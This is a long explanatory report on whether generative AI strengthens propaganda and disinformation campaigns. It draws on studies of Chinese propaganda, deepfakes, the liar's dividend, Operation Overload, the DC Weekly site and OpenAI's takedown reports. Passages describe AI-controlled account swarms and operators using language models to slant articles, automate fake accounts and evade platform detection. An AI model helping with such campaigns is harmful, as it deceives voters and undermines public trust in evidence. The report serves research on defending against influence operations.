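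Some propaganda may work because it is expensive. Haifeng Huang, a political scientist, argued in a 2015 article in *Comparative Politics* that crude propaganda can deter dissent without persuading anyone, because it shows how strong the government is. A blog post with the same title as the article, *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), compares this to Trajan's Column in Rome, which has 184 carved scenes of the emperor's conquest of Dacia. People on the ground can't make out most of the scenes, but the historian Paul Veyne thought this hardly mattered, because the column expressed Trajan's power by its presence and its excess. In Spence's terms, the column signals strength because a weak ruler couldn't afford it.

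Huang's evidence came from students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8% said they studied even somewhat actively for them. Among students with similar grades and backgrounds, those who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government but less willing to take part in dissent. The blog post accepts the finding but questions the mechanism, since students who remember more may simply be better at judging how strong the government is.

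*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) avoids that problem with an experiment that randomly assigned 598 Chinese internet users to see one of three real pieces of propaganda or none. The pieces were a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, a vehement editorial against a critic, and a report that 95% of overseas viewers had liked a widely mocked television gala. People who saw propaganda had a lower opinion of their country and government than those who didn't. They were also less willing to protest, by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.12, so the true effect could be very small.

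These results predate generative AI, but they suggest what might happen when propaganda costs nothing. If propaganda intimidates people because it is expensive, a government that fills a platform with machine-written praise should intimidate nobody but may still irritate people. It would then suffer the backlash Huang found without the deterrence.

But Huang suggests that officials find crude propaganda easier to produce than subtle propaganda, and that imposing it on a whole country is what takes a strong state. His example is China's main television news programme, which reaches the whole nation at seven every evening although many viewers dislike and ridicule it. AI can write the script, but it doesn't give a weak government control of every channel. Crude propaganda should therefore keep its force as a display of strength where a state controls distribution and lose it where anyone can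 post.

A covert campaign hides its sponsor, so it can't use this signal on the sponsor's behalf. It can fake the strength of a movement, but a crowd of accounts is no longer even evidence that someone was willing to pay for it. Cheap production therefore probably weakens the signal most in the case of fake crowds.

### Faked photographs

Photography went through a similar crisis of trust. In 1869 William Mumler stood trial over "spirit photographs", double exposures that he presented as pictures of ghosts. Afterwards the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) uses this history to argue that predictions of disaster from deepfakes are overblown.

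Habgood-Coote argues mainly against Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). Rini argues that recordings keep testimony honest because speakers know that others can use them to check what they say. On her account, watching a video used to be like seeing the event, with no need to trust anyone. Once convincing fakes exist, viewers have to trust whoever made the video, so it is no longer an independent check on what people say.

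Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were always relying on other people. A photograph is good evidence only if the people who design cameras, take pictures and publish them follow suitable norms, and others enforce those norms. On his view, deepfakes are one more violation of these norms, alongside misleading edits and false captions. They make video less reliable but don't change the kind of knowledge it provides. He adds that anyone who thinks this much faking destroys all knowledge from video would have to say the same about photographs for much of their history.

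Faked photographs were common. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold pictures of Paris Commune atrocities that he had made by pasting the heads of real communards onto actors' bodies. Newspapers routinely altered photographs, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". By then, reporters who wanted to be known for facts had made "fake" an insult, and press photographers later did the same. The *New York Evening Graphic* still printed composite pictures of scandals in the 1920s and 1930s, and faking became less common only after that.

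This history supports the claim that trust can survive many fakes. But faking did not decline until more than sixty years after Mumler's trial. Appert's pictures appeared while France was still dealing with the aftermath of the Commune, and norms that developed decades later did not help the people he had smeared. Online audiences might adjust faster, but a campaign aimed at one election can succeed if they adjust even a few weeks too late.

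The norms also worked on people who had something to lose, such as photographers whose editors could sack them. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says that people trust photographs because manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". Nobody can sack an anonymous account, so the parallel gives good reason to expect that pictures from established newspapers will stay credible, but much less reason to expect it of a stranger's clip. Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is also out of date. He described most deepfakes as unconvincing, with examples from 2022 such as a video in which the Ukrainian president's head sat off-centre on his neck. His argument about norms doesn't depend on this, but viewers now have to rely on those norms much more.

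Other philosophers reject the apocalypse but disagree about which dangers remain. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* recommends that people become sceptical of all images again, as they had reason to be before photography. Deepfakes would then stop fooling them, but officials could also lie without fear of being exposed by a recording, and Rini values that check. *Deepfakes and Democracy* holds that the standard pessimism is mistaken but the real danger is worse, because the existence of deepfakes counts against reforming politics to be more truth-oriented.

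### Email spam

Email is a more encouraging precedent, because defences developed within years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay discusses phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to steal personal information or card details. Language models can write convincing phishing messages, but according to the essay, this probably doesn't make the attacks much more effective. Filters check the sender and other data about the message as well as its text, so rewording it helps the attacker only slightly, if at all. The attacker also needs a payload, such as a link or an attachment, which software can inspect. Ordinary spam filters also check senders, so someone who sends a lot of junk soon has trouble reaching inboxes.

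Filters caught most spam before readers had to judge it, so the precedent is evidence for gatekeepers, not for readers' epistemic vigilance. Email providers also had a strong motive to filter, since hardly any customer wants spam. A social platform, by contrast, earns money when people keep watching, and some of its users enjoy false stories. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that a small, very active group consumes most misinformation. The Knight essay reports that YouTube, Instagram and other platforms weakened their protections against misinformation ahead of the 2024 American election.

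A political lie also doesn't need to carry anything a filter can check, such as a link. A filter can check where a link leads, but it can't check in the same way whether a minister took a bribe. Platforms could still judge senders, as spam filters do, for example by showing posts from new accounts to fewer people until those accounts have a track record. This would make throwaway accounts less useful to campaigns, but it would also limit the reach of a genuine witness who had just joined.

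## The case that saturation strengthens campaigns

Wariness mainly protects people from campaigns that depend on being believed. People who think saturation strengthens campaigns point to tactics that can work even if nobody believes a particular story, such as burying news, wasting fact-checkers' time and getting real evidence dismissed. They also worry about fake crowds. These only work if people take them for real, but AI makes them much more convincing.

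### Burying the news

In her 2018 book *Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes three ways a government can keep people from information: frighten those who share it, make it slow or awkward to reach, or flood the channel with other material. Citizens are least likely to notice flooding. Someone who runs into a blocked page knows the authorities are hiding something and may go looking for it, but someone whose feed is full of posts about patriotic anniversaries reads those instead.

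Suppose a channel carries 1,000 posts, of which 100 are about a protest, and a user reads 20 at random. The user has about a 12% chance of seeing nothing about the protest. If a campaign adds 9,000 posts on other subjects, that chance rises to about 82%, whether or not the user believes any of the new posts.

The best evidence of a government doing this comes from a leak. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examines emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. In them, workers reported more than 43,000 posts they had written in 2013 and 2014 while posing as ordinary people. Scaling up from the district, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China.

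King and colleagues found that people who wrote social media posts for the Chinese government avoided arguments and mostly cheered for China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime. Most journalists and activists had thought that these writers argued the government's side. The posts came in bursts, often around unrest or events that might set it off.

The estimate depends on how typical Zhanggong was. Even if it is accurate, 448 million posts is a small number for a country of China's size. About half of them went on government websites, and the rest made up about one in 178 posts on commercial social media. Spread evenly, they would hardly have diluted other posts, so any distraction must have come from concentrating them on a few sites and days. The emails show what the government posted, but they don't show whether readers lost interest in the protests.

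People had long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as 2 million people for this work. A small group without state backing could now produce as many posts with a language model. But the Chinese government also had power over the platforms. In a 2013 study, the same three researchers found that its censors deleted posts that might lead to street protests but often left criticism of officials up, so it is hard to know how much flooding would have achieved without the deletions. A foreign campaign on X can't delete other people's posts, and ranking algorithms show most posts to almost nobody, so adding 9,000 decoys would do less there than in the example.

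Russia has flooded foreign audiences without that kind of control. In 2016 Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called Russia's method a "firehose of falsehood". It puts out a lot of material through many channels, quickly and repetitively, without regard for whether the stories are true or consistent. Generative AI makes this cheaper. A campaign that doesn't check its stories can publish before reporters reach the scene, and it can produce contradictory versions as easily as consistent ones. Paul and Matthews thought the method could persuade as well as confuse, partly because repetition makes claims familiar. However, they relied largely on general psychology research to explain why it might work, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in what audiences believed.

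### Wearing out the fact-checkers

Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, is a Russian-aligned campaign running since 2023. It makes fake videos and images, many with the stolen logos of news organisations, then emails journalists and fact-checkers asking them to investigate. The first report on the campaign, *Operation Overload* (2024) by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, counted nearly 2,400 tweets targeting more than 800 organisations, and more than 200 emails to newsrooms.

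A campaign can benefit from alerting the people who expose fakes, which it would normally avoid, because checking an invented video leaves them less time for other work. Gilbert's WIRED article, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, describes another aim, which is to get the material onto a real news site, even with the word "FAKE" across it.

AI has increased the campaign's output. Gilbert reports that researchers found 230 different items from the year to June 2024 and 587 from the eight months to May 2025, so the monthly rate nearly quadrupled. The researchers attribute this to free AI tools that anyone can use. He also reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients. This is probably an upper limit, since CheckFirst recorded just over 700 emails, and sending each one to 240 recipients would make about 168,000. One organisation that analysed its own inbox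 had received 339, and about a third of the images in them were wholly or partly AI-generated. The emails coincided with major political events and public holidays, when fact-checkers are probably either busy or short of staff.

The campaign was still active in 2026. Between 30 June and 28 August, *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) documented 141 different videos about German state and local elections. They falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption and addiction, among other things. At that rate, the campaign would make more videos about German elections in a year than the 750 or so fact checks and related pieces that Full Fact published in 2025. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% of fact-checking organisations reported falling revenue and 67.2% described their finances as vulnerable.

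Fact-checkers don't have to investigate every video from scratch, though, because Overload keeps using stolen logos, AI voiceovers and QR codes that analysts can recognise. In *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, recommends reporting on the campaign only if it attracts real engagement or changes tactics, or if large datasets reveal patterns that help people detect it. But fact-checkers who learn to ignore such emails might also ignore a genuine tip from a stranger.

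Few real people seem to engage with Overload's posts. In the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73% of the posts ISD sampled, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90%. ISD found no notable engagement from real users with the rest. This is good evidence that the campaign persuades few people, but it is less useful for judging how much of the fact-checkers' time the campaign takes up.

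A campaign that produces a lot may also need only an occasional success. Of 135 items that ISD found in early 2025, one reached millions of people, a video falsely claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. Accounts unconnected to the campaign reposted it. If the same success rate held for all 587 items, about four would have spread that far. One success is too few to establish a rate, but if luck largely determines what spreads, a campaign that can produce items cheaply has more chances to succeed.

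### Crowds of invented people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes a more ambitious use of AI. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories but work towards a shared goal. The accounts would vary their wording, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and be able to operate on several platforms. Unlike accounts in older bot networks, they could differ in slang, opinions and posting habits, and could spend months taking part in a community before trying to influence it.

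The worry is that people treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against a rumour, and each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent witnesses multiply the odds that it is true by 3 five times, or 243, so the reader should be about 96% sure. If all five accounts repeat one witness, the odds should be multiplied by 3 only once, which leaves the reader about 23% sure. If one operator invented all five and would have done so whether or not the rumour was true, they provide no evidence, but a swarm makes them look like five independent witnesses.

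Readers who suspect that online crowds are fake can discount them, but then they discount real ones too. Schroeder and colleagues expect that both users and ranking algorithms would fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, so attention would shift from ordinary citizens to celebrities and politicians. They suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news of a swarm can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. Swarms could also silence journalists or dissidents by harassing them until they withdraw from public life, even if nobody believed the abuse.

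This case is still mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize", and they expect platforms to step in if users start leaving. They acknowledge that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would reduce. But writing posts faster would not by itself show them to the other 99% of users.

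Overload's record also suggests that campaigns don't always use the best methods available, so software for creating a more convincing fake crowd may exist well before operators bother to use it. In 2025 one of Overload's bot networks on X was still making all its reposts of a given post within the same minute, ISD found, and some of the campaign's TikTok videos had more likes than views.

### Calling real evidence fake

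The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who introduced the term "liar's dividend" in 2019, argued that false claims that a real recording is a deepfake become more believable as the public learns about the technology. Warnings about AI fakes can therefore also help liars. In the worked example of saturation, a calibrated reader's belief in a true item fell from 0.91 to 0.09 as fakes multiplied. A minister filmed taking a bribe would benefit from that fall without making any fakes.

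In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea with five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The scandals involved four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement that dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

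Only the first and fourth experiments used video as well as text. The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Scandal shown as | Stressing uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
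| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | 0.14 |

For text, the effect is large enough to matter. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the false denials. Even members of the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

But politicians could deny scandals long before deepfakes, so measuring what saturation adds requires comparing these claims with an ordinary denial. Schiff and colleagues did this for text in their third experiment, with 2,996 people. Stressing uncertainty beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but beat a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the dividend may therefore be the effect of denial itself. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also have become more effective in today's information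 environment, a possibility their experiment couldn't test.

It is also unclear whether people believed the politicians. In the fifth experiment, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false denial. Three earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear effect on belief. In the four experiments that measured trust in the media, the denials didn't lower it compared with silence. A campaign to make people give up on news would therefore gain little from a single false denial, though many denials over several years might have a different effect.

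The weak results for video are less reassuring now because the last experiment took place in November 2022, when hardly anyone could make a realistic clip by typing a description. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% in under two years, and the only clear effect for video came at the end of that period. But that was one result out of four, and it came just after an election, when people may have been more willing to rally to their side.

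Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians fared better when they called a real video a deepfake than when they apologised for it. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and said that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the clip a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

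Much of that gap may come from the harm an apology does by confirming the accusation. Grohmann and colleagues had no comparison group that saw silence or a plain denial. They estimated that only 0.20 of the overall 1.22-point difference came from people being more inclined to think the video was fake. The deepfake claim did make people more inclined to think so, and for one politician the average judgement moved from about "undecided" to 5.21, where 7 meant "technically manipulated". This suggests that a false claim can now cast doubt on a genuine video, at least when viewers don't know the politician and have no other information.

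Real scandals usually come with more information, such as the name of the outlet, other witnesses and sometimes a fact check. In another experiment, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that a fact check can eliminate the liar's gains. If so, a campaign that keeps fact-checkers busy may also help politicians unconnected to it.

### Real pictures that people dismissed

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

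This differs slightly from the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron described, because the accounts that dismissed the photograph weren't trying to escape blame for the strike, but anyone who wanted to play down the deaths could still benefit. Alimardani and Rigot also trace the disbelief to decades of lies by the Iranian state. They write that during the attacks of June 2025, many Iranians assumed the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll until they saw the consequences. AI gave people a convenient reason to reject the photograph, but many would have distrusted that minister anyway.

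People with no political role can also face doubts about whether they are real. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles, but people had learned to treat garbled lettering as a sign of AI, and he spent hours arguing that he was real.

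Vlachakis (2026), in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), collects other cases of genuine videos that people rejected as fake, including ones involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The Tesla case shows that claiming a recording is fake can fail. In 2023 the company's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk about its driver-assistance software might be deepfakes. A California judge rejected the argument and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

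These cases show that false dismissals happen, but not how often they succeed, because nobody counts the genuine videos that people accepted. Political loyalty probably decides whether many of them succeed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined responses to a fake recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order an attack on civilians. People generally distrusted it, but mostly because it clashed with their political views, not because they had detected signs of AI. The same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording that clashed with their views.

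### What politicians do when nobody is recording

Rini argues that the possibility of being recorded makes speakers careful to be honest, even when nobody has recorded them. She calls this an epistemic backstop.

The risk of being recorded works like any other deterrent. Suppose a minister would gain 5 by lying about a private meeting, there is a 30% chance that someone recorded it, and the minister would lose 20 if exposed. The expected loss is 6, so the minister tells the truth. If half the public would dismiss the recording as AI and the loss from exposure falls to 10, the expected loss is only 3, and the minister lies. With these numbers, the loss from exposure only has to fall by a little more than a sixth before lying becomes worthwhile. For a minister with much more to lose, it would have to fall by a larger share.

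If Rini is right, a small liar's dividend could do more harm than the experiments suggest. They measure how the public reacts to a scandal after it comes out, so they can't detect the extra misconduct by officials who have become less afraid of being recorded.

In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini says that when Photoshop made still images easy to alter, people could fall back on audio and video. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she says, and she isn't sure there is another ledge below this one. She suggests that something like 3D video, which was then difficult and expensive to fake, might replace ordinary recordings for a while. Otherwise people could judge a recording only by the reputation of whoever passed it on.

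Habgood-Coote answers that viewers always relied on the people who made and published recordings. This weakens the idea that something unique is disappearing, but the deterrence problem remains. The minister cares only about whether the public will believe the recording, which depends a good deal on who has it. Claiming that it is AI-generated is risky if a newspaper reporter made it and two other people were in the room, but the minister has much less to fear than before if the only copy comes from a junior official with no public reputation.

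## The case that volume matters little, and the record of exposed campaigns

On the third view, campaigns already have enough content but lack willing audiences. If so, a campaign that adopts AI should publish more but reach about as many people as before.

### Supply, distribution and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that extra misinformation can spread further only if people want more than they can already find, or if producers have been unable to make enough. They think neither is true. Inventing a story was always easy, most false posts already go unnoticed, and a new one mainly has to fit a narrative its readers already like. They limit their argument to rich democracies, where reliable news is far more common than misinformation. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal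 of reliable news for misinformation to overtake reliable news.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", because the hard part was always getting disinformation in front of people. How much a cost reduction helps depends on how much of the budget goes to writing. If a campaign spends a tenth of its money on writing and the rest on adverts, accounts and influencers, free writing would let it buy about 11% more distribution. If it spends half on writing, it could buy twice as much distribution as before.

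AI can also reduce some of the work of distribution. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. They also used it to polish a report on how to build a Facebook audience without getting caught. Even so, they attracted hardly any audience.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, divide the fear of a flood into three premises: that AI helps producers of misinformation more than honest publishers, that the output reaches people, and that it then persuades them. They grant the first for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck, since people have limited time and most rely on a few sources they trust. They accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate. This exception is important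 because a campaign that invents a scandal about a little-known candidate may face no competing messages.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly succeeds with people who already agree with it. These people don't need a polished fake, and some will share content they know is false. If so, more content would mainly give a small group of partisans more to choose from. That could still do harm by making them angrier or more likely to vote. Schiff, one of the researchers who tested the liar's dividend, says in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that deepfakes in the 2024 American campaign seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

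*Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India, criticises Simon, Kapoor and their co-authors for putting too much weight on technical limits such as cost and distribution. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Whether a piece caught on depended heavily on its social context. If that is right, a foreign operator who doesn't understand local politics will struggle even with an excellent model.

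### What political advertising achieves

Mass persuasion seems to be hard even for political advertisers. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a real campaign. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted voters it considered persuadable, most of whom knew little about politics. The researchers compared 1,711,547 voters in the treatment group, who were each shown an average of 754 adverts, with 287,735 voters whom the campaign had left out at random.

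Turnout in the treatment group was 0.06 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 lower to 0.17 higher, so the average effect was practically zero. The adverts seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among voters leaning towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between these two effects was only just statistically significant.

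The *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts the spending at $4.46 per voter, or about 0.6 cents per advert shown. At that rate, the $150,000 that Russia spent on Facebook adverts in 2016 would have covered about 34,000 voters. Even if half of them had responded like the Biden leaners and half like the Trump leaners, the favoured candidate would have gained only about 120 votes. Aggarwal and colleagues also think it implausible that those adverts changed turnout enough to affect the result.

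Their trial couldn't measure how people voted. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) tested this in Florida's 2018 elections by randomly choosing the postcode areas in which Facebook and Instagram users saw Democratic adverts. People saw the adverts more than 1.1 million times, though only about 100,000 times in full, and the effects were very small. Simon and Altay also cite a 2017 review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

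These trials are good evidence that repetition alone moves few voters in a big election, but weaker evidence about other kinds of campaign. Voters in battleground states already see a great many political adverts, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, so one more campaign adds less there than it would in a quieter race. Adverts also mostly repeat familiar arguments about familiar candidates, whereas a forged recording gives people new, false information. And the trials didn't test whether people became confused about what was true, which is the only aim of some campaigns.

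### The 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI for each of the 39 deceptive cases, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The best-known case was a robocall in which a fake Biden asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. But a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have gaps. A similar list that the German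 Marshall Fund started earlier has 133 entries.

A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake, but the cost adds up over hundreds. At $300 each, the 587 items that Operation Overload published in eight months would have cost about $176,000. A government can easily afford that, but a handful of activists probably can't. So the comparison is convincing for governments and for campaigns that rely on one well-timed fake, but much less so for small groups that want to publish in bulk.

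Other counts from that period also found little AI content. Simon and Altay cite a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen of which contained AI content, and a count of 16 viral cases in the British general election. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's major elections. The most worrying case came from Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election. The candidate lost, but many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which may explain both the result and the recording's popularity.

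Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones, because strong effects would have produced visible signs such as polling discrepancies.

These counts are already out of date. EDMO and Full Fact both reported AI shares of a fifth or more during 2026. Fact-checkers choose different items, so the comparison with 2024 is loose, but the increase is too large to ignore. It doesn't refute the third view by itself, because AI's share would also have risen if propagandists had replaced miscaptioned photographs with AI clips and people saw no more false content overall. Researchers would have to track the total amount of false content people see to tell replacement from growth.

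### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The most direct test of what AI does for a campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, during which the operators changed how they worked.

Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they used an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers know this partly because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes. In one, the model described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump, which the operators had requested in the prompt. In others, it scored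 a source article's importance, presumably to help the operators choose what to run.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues left a two-month slump just before the switch out of that baseline, so the increase from the level just before the switch was larger. They can't rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time.

The subject matter changed too. Wack and colleagues compared June with October using a classifier that scores how well a description fits an article, from 0 to 1.

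| Description | June 2023, before AI | October 2023, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 explains some of this, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They also report that topic diversity, measured by entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But they calculated entropy for each article and then averaged, so the figure reflects how much a typical article mixed topics. A site that covered every subject would score zero if each article stuck to one. The wider range of sources is better evidence that AI broadened the site. Mainstream articles lacked the slant the operators wanted, but the operators could now use the model to add it.

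Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Reading either kind substantially raised agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI versions did well, given that the older articles had come from professional propagandists and partisan writers.

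In this report's formula, *N* × *v* × *e*, the number of items *N* rose 2.4-fold and the effect per view *e* stayed about the same. The study didn't measure *v*, the average number of views per item. If *v* fell to 1/2.4 of its earlier level, the operators gained nothing in total persuasion. AI let them produce more without the usual loss of quality, but the study didn't test the third view's main claim, that distribution limits campaigns.

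Wack and colleagues think most of these articles served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper when it published its invented stories, of which there were more than a dozen. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, shared one about the Ukrainian president buying luxury yachts. Unread articles can help a campaign in this way. But the site already had plenty of them before AI, from copying, so the number of articles probably mattered less than the fact that searching for a sentence no longer led to the original.

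AI may also make exposure less damaging, because an operation that can fill a replacement website within days loses less when one is exposed. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that the site was part of a Russian operation. In the following months, several fake local newspapers appeared that used the same methods.

### How far exposed campaigns spread

OpenAI has rated operations that used its models on the six-category Breakout Scale since May 2024.

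| Exposed | Operation | Origin | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar, Doppelganger, Spamouflage, International Union of Virtual Media, Zero Zeno | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | None above 2 |
| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line | China | 2 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | 1 |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | 2 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Low 3 |

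The five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) used AI to write more text with fewer language errors. Some also generated replies to their own posts to look popular. None attracted much engagement from real people. Nine-emdash Line posted many comments on several platforms, but OpenAI found that most got little or no response.

The two campaigns from June 2026 did no better with newer models. In Data Center Bandwagon, accounts posing as Americans complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. In Tech and Tariffs, fake accounts attacked American trade policy with comments and cartoons of Trump. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports ratings of 1 and 2 and little evidence that either campaign got attention outside its own network.

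OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the strongest evidence that distribution is important. In an operation OpenAI called Fish Food, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This comes close to an experiment that keeps the content the same and varies the distribution, but nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random, and the operators may have given the best ones to their most popular accounts.

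The highest rating in the table, a low 3, went to an operation built around a fake research institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its typical social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators still copied much of their material. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site. One rating of 3 after a run of 1s and 2s is too little evidence to show a trend.

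Outside investigators have seen similar results. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that Doppelganger's posts each got a handful of views at most. But the same article cites a Microsoft report that AI-generated images in Chinese propaganda had drawn more engagement from real users. If so, better content can increase reach somewhat, even without better distribution.

### Who gets caught

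The ratings only cover campaigns that somebody caught, and the way investigators look for campaigns affects which ones they find. An AI company can spot operators from what they type into its product, even if nobody reads the output, so it will catch many that failed. Reporters are more likely to investigate a story that has already spread. DC Weekly isn't in OpenAI's table, but its yacht story would qualify for category 5 because politicians repeated it. An AI company may also ban an operation before it has had time to grow, and the operation's low rating then partly reflects the early ban.

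A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese AI models that run on local computers. OpenAI learned all this only because the user wanted help with editing. The case shows that very large operations can do most of their work on systems that OpenAI can't monitor, though it doesn't show that hidden operations succeed more often.

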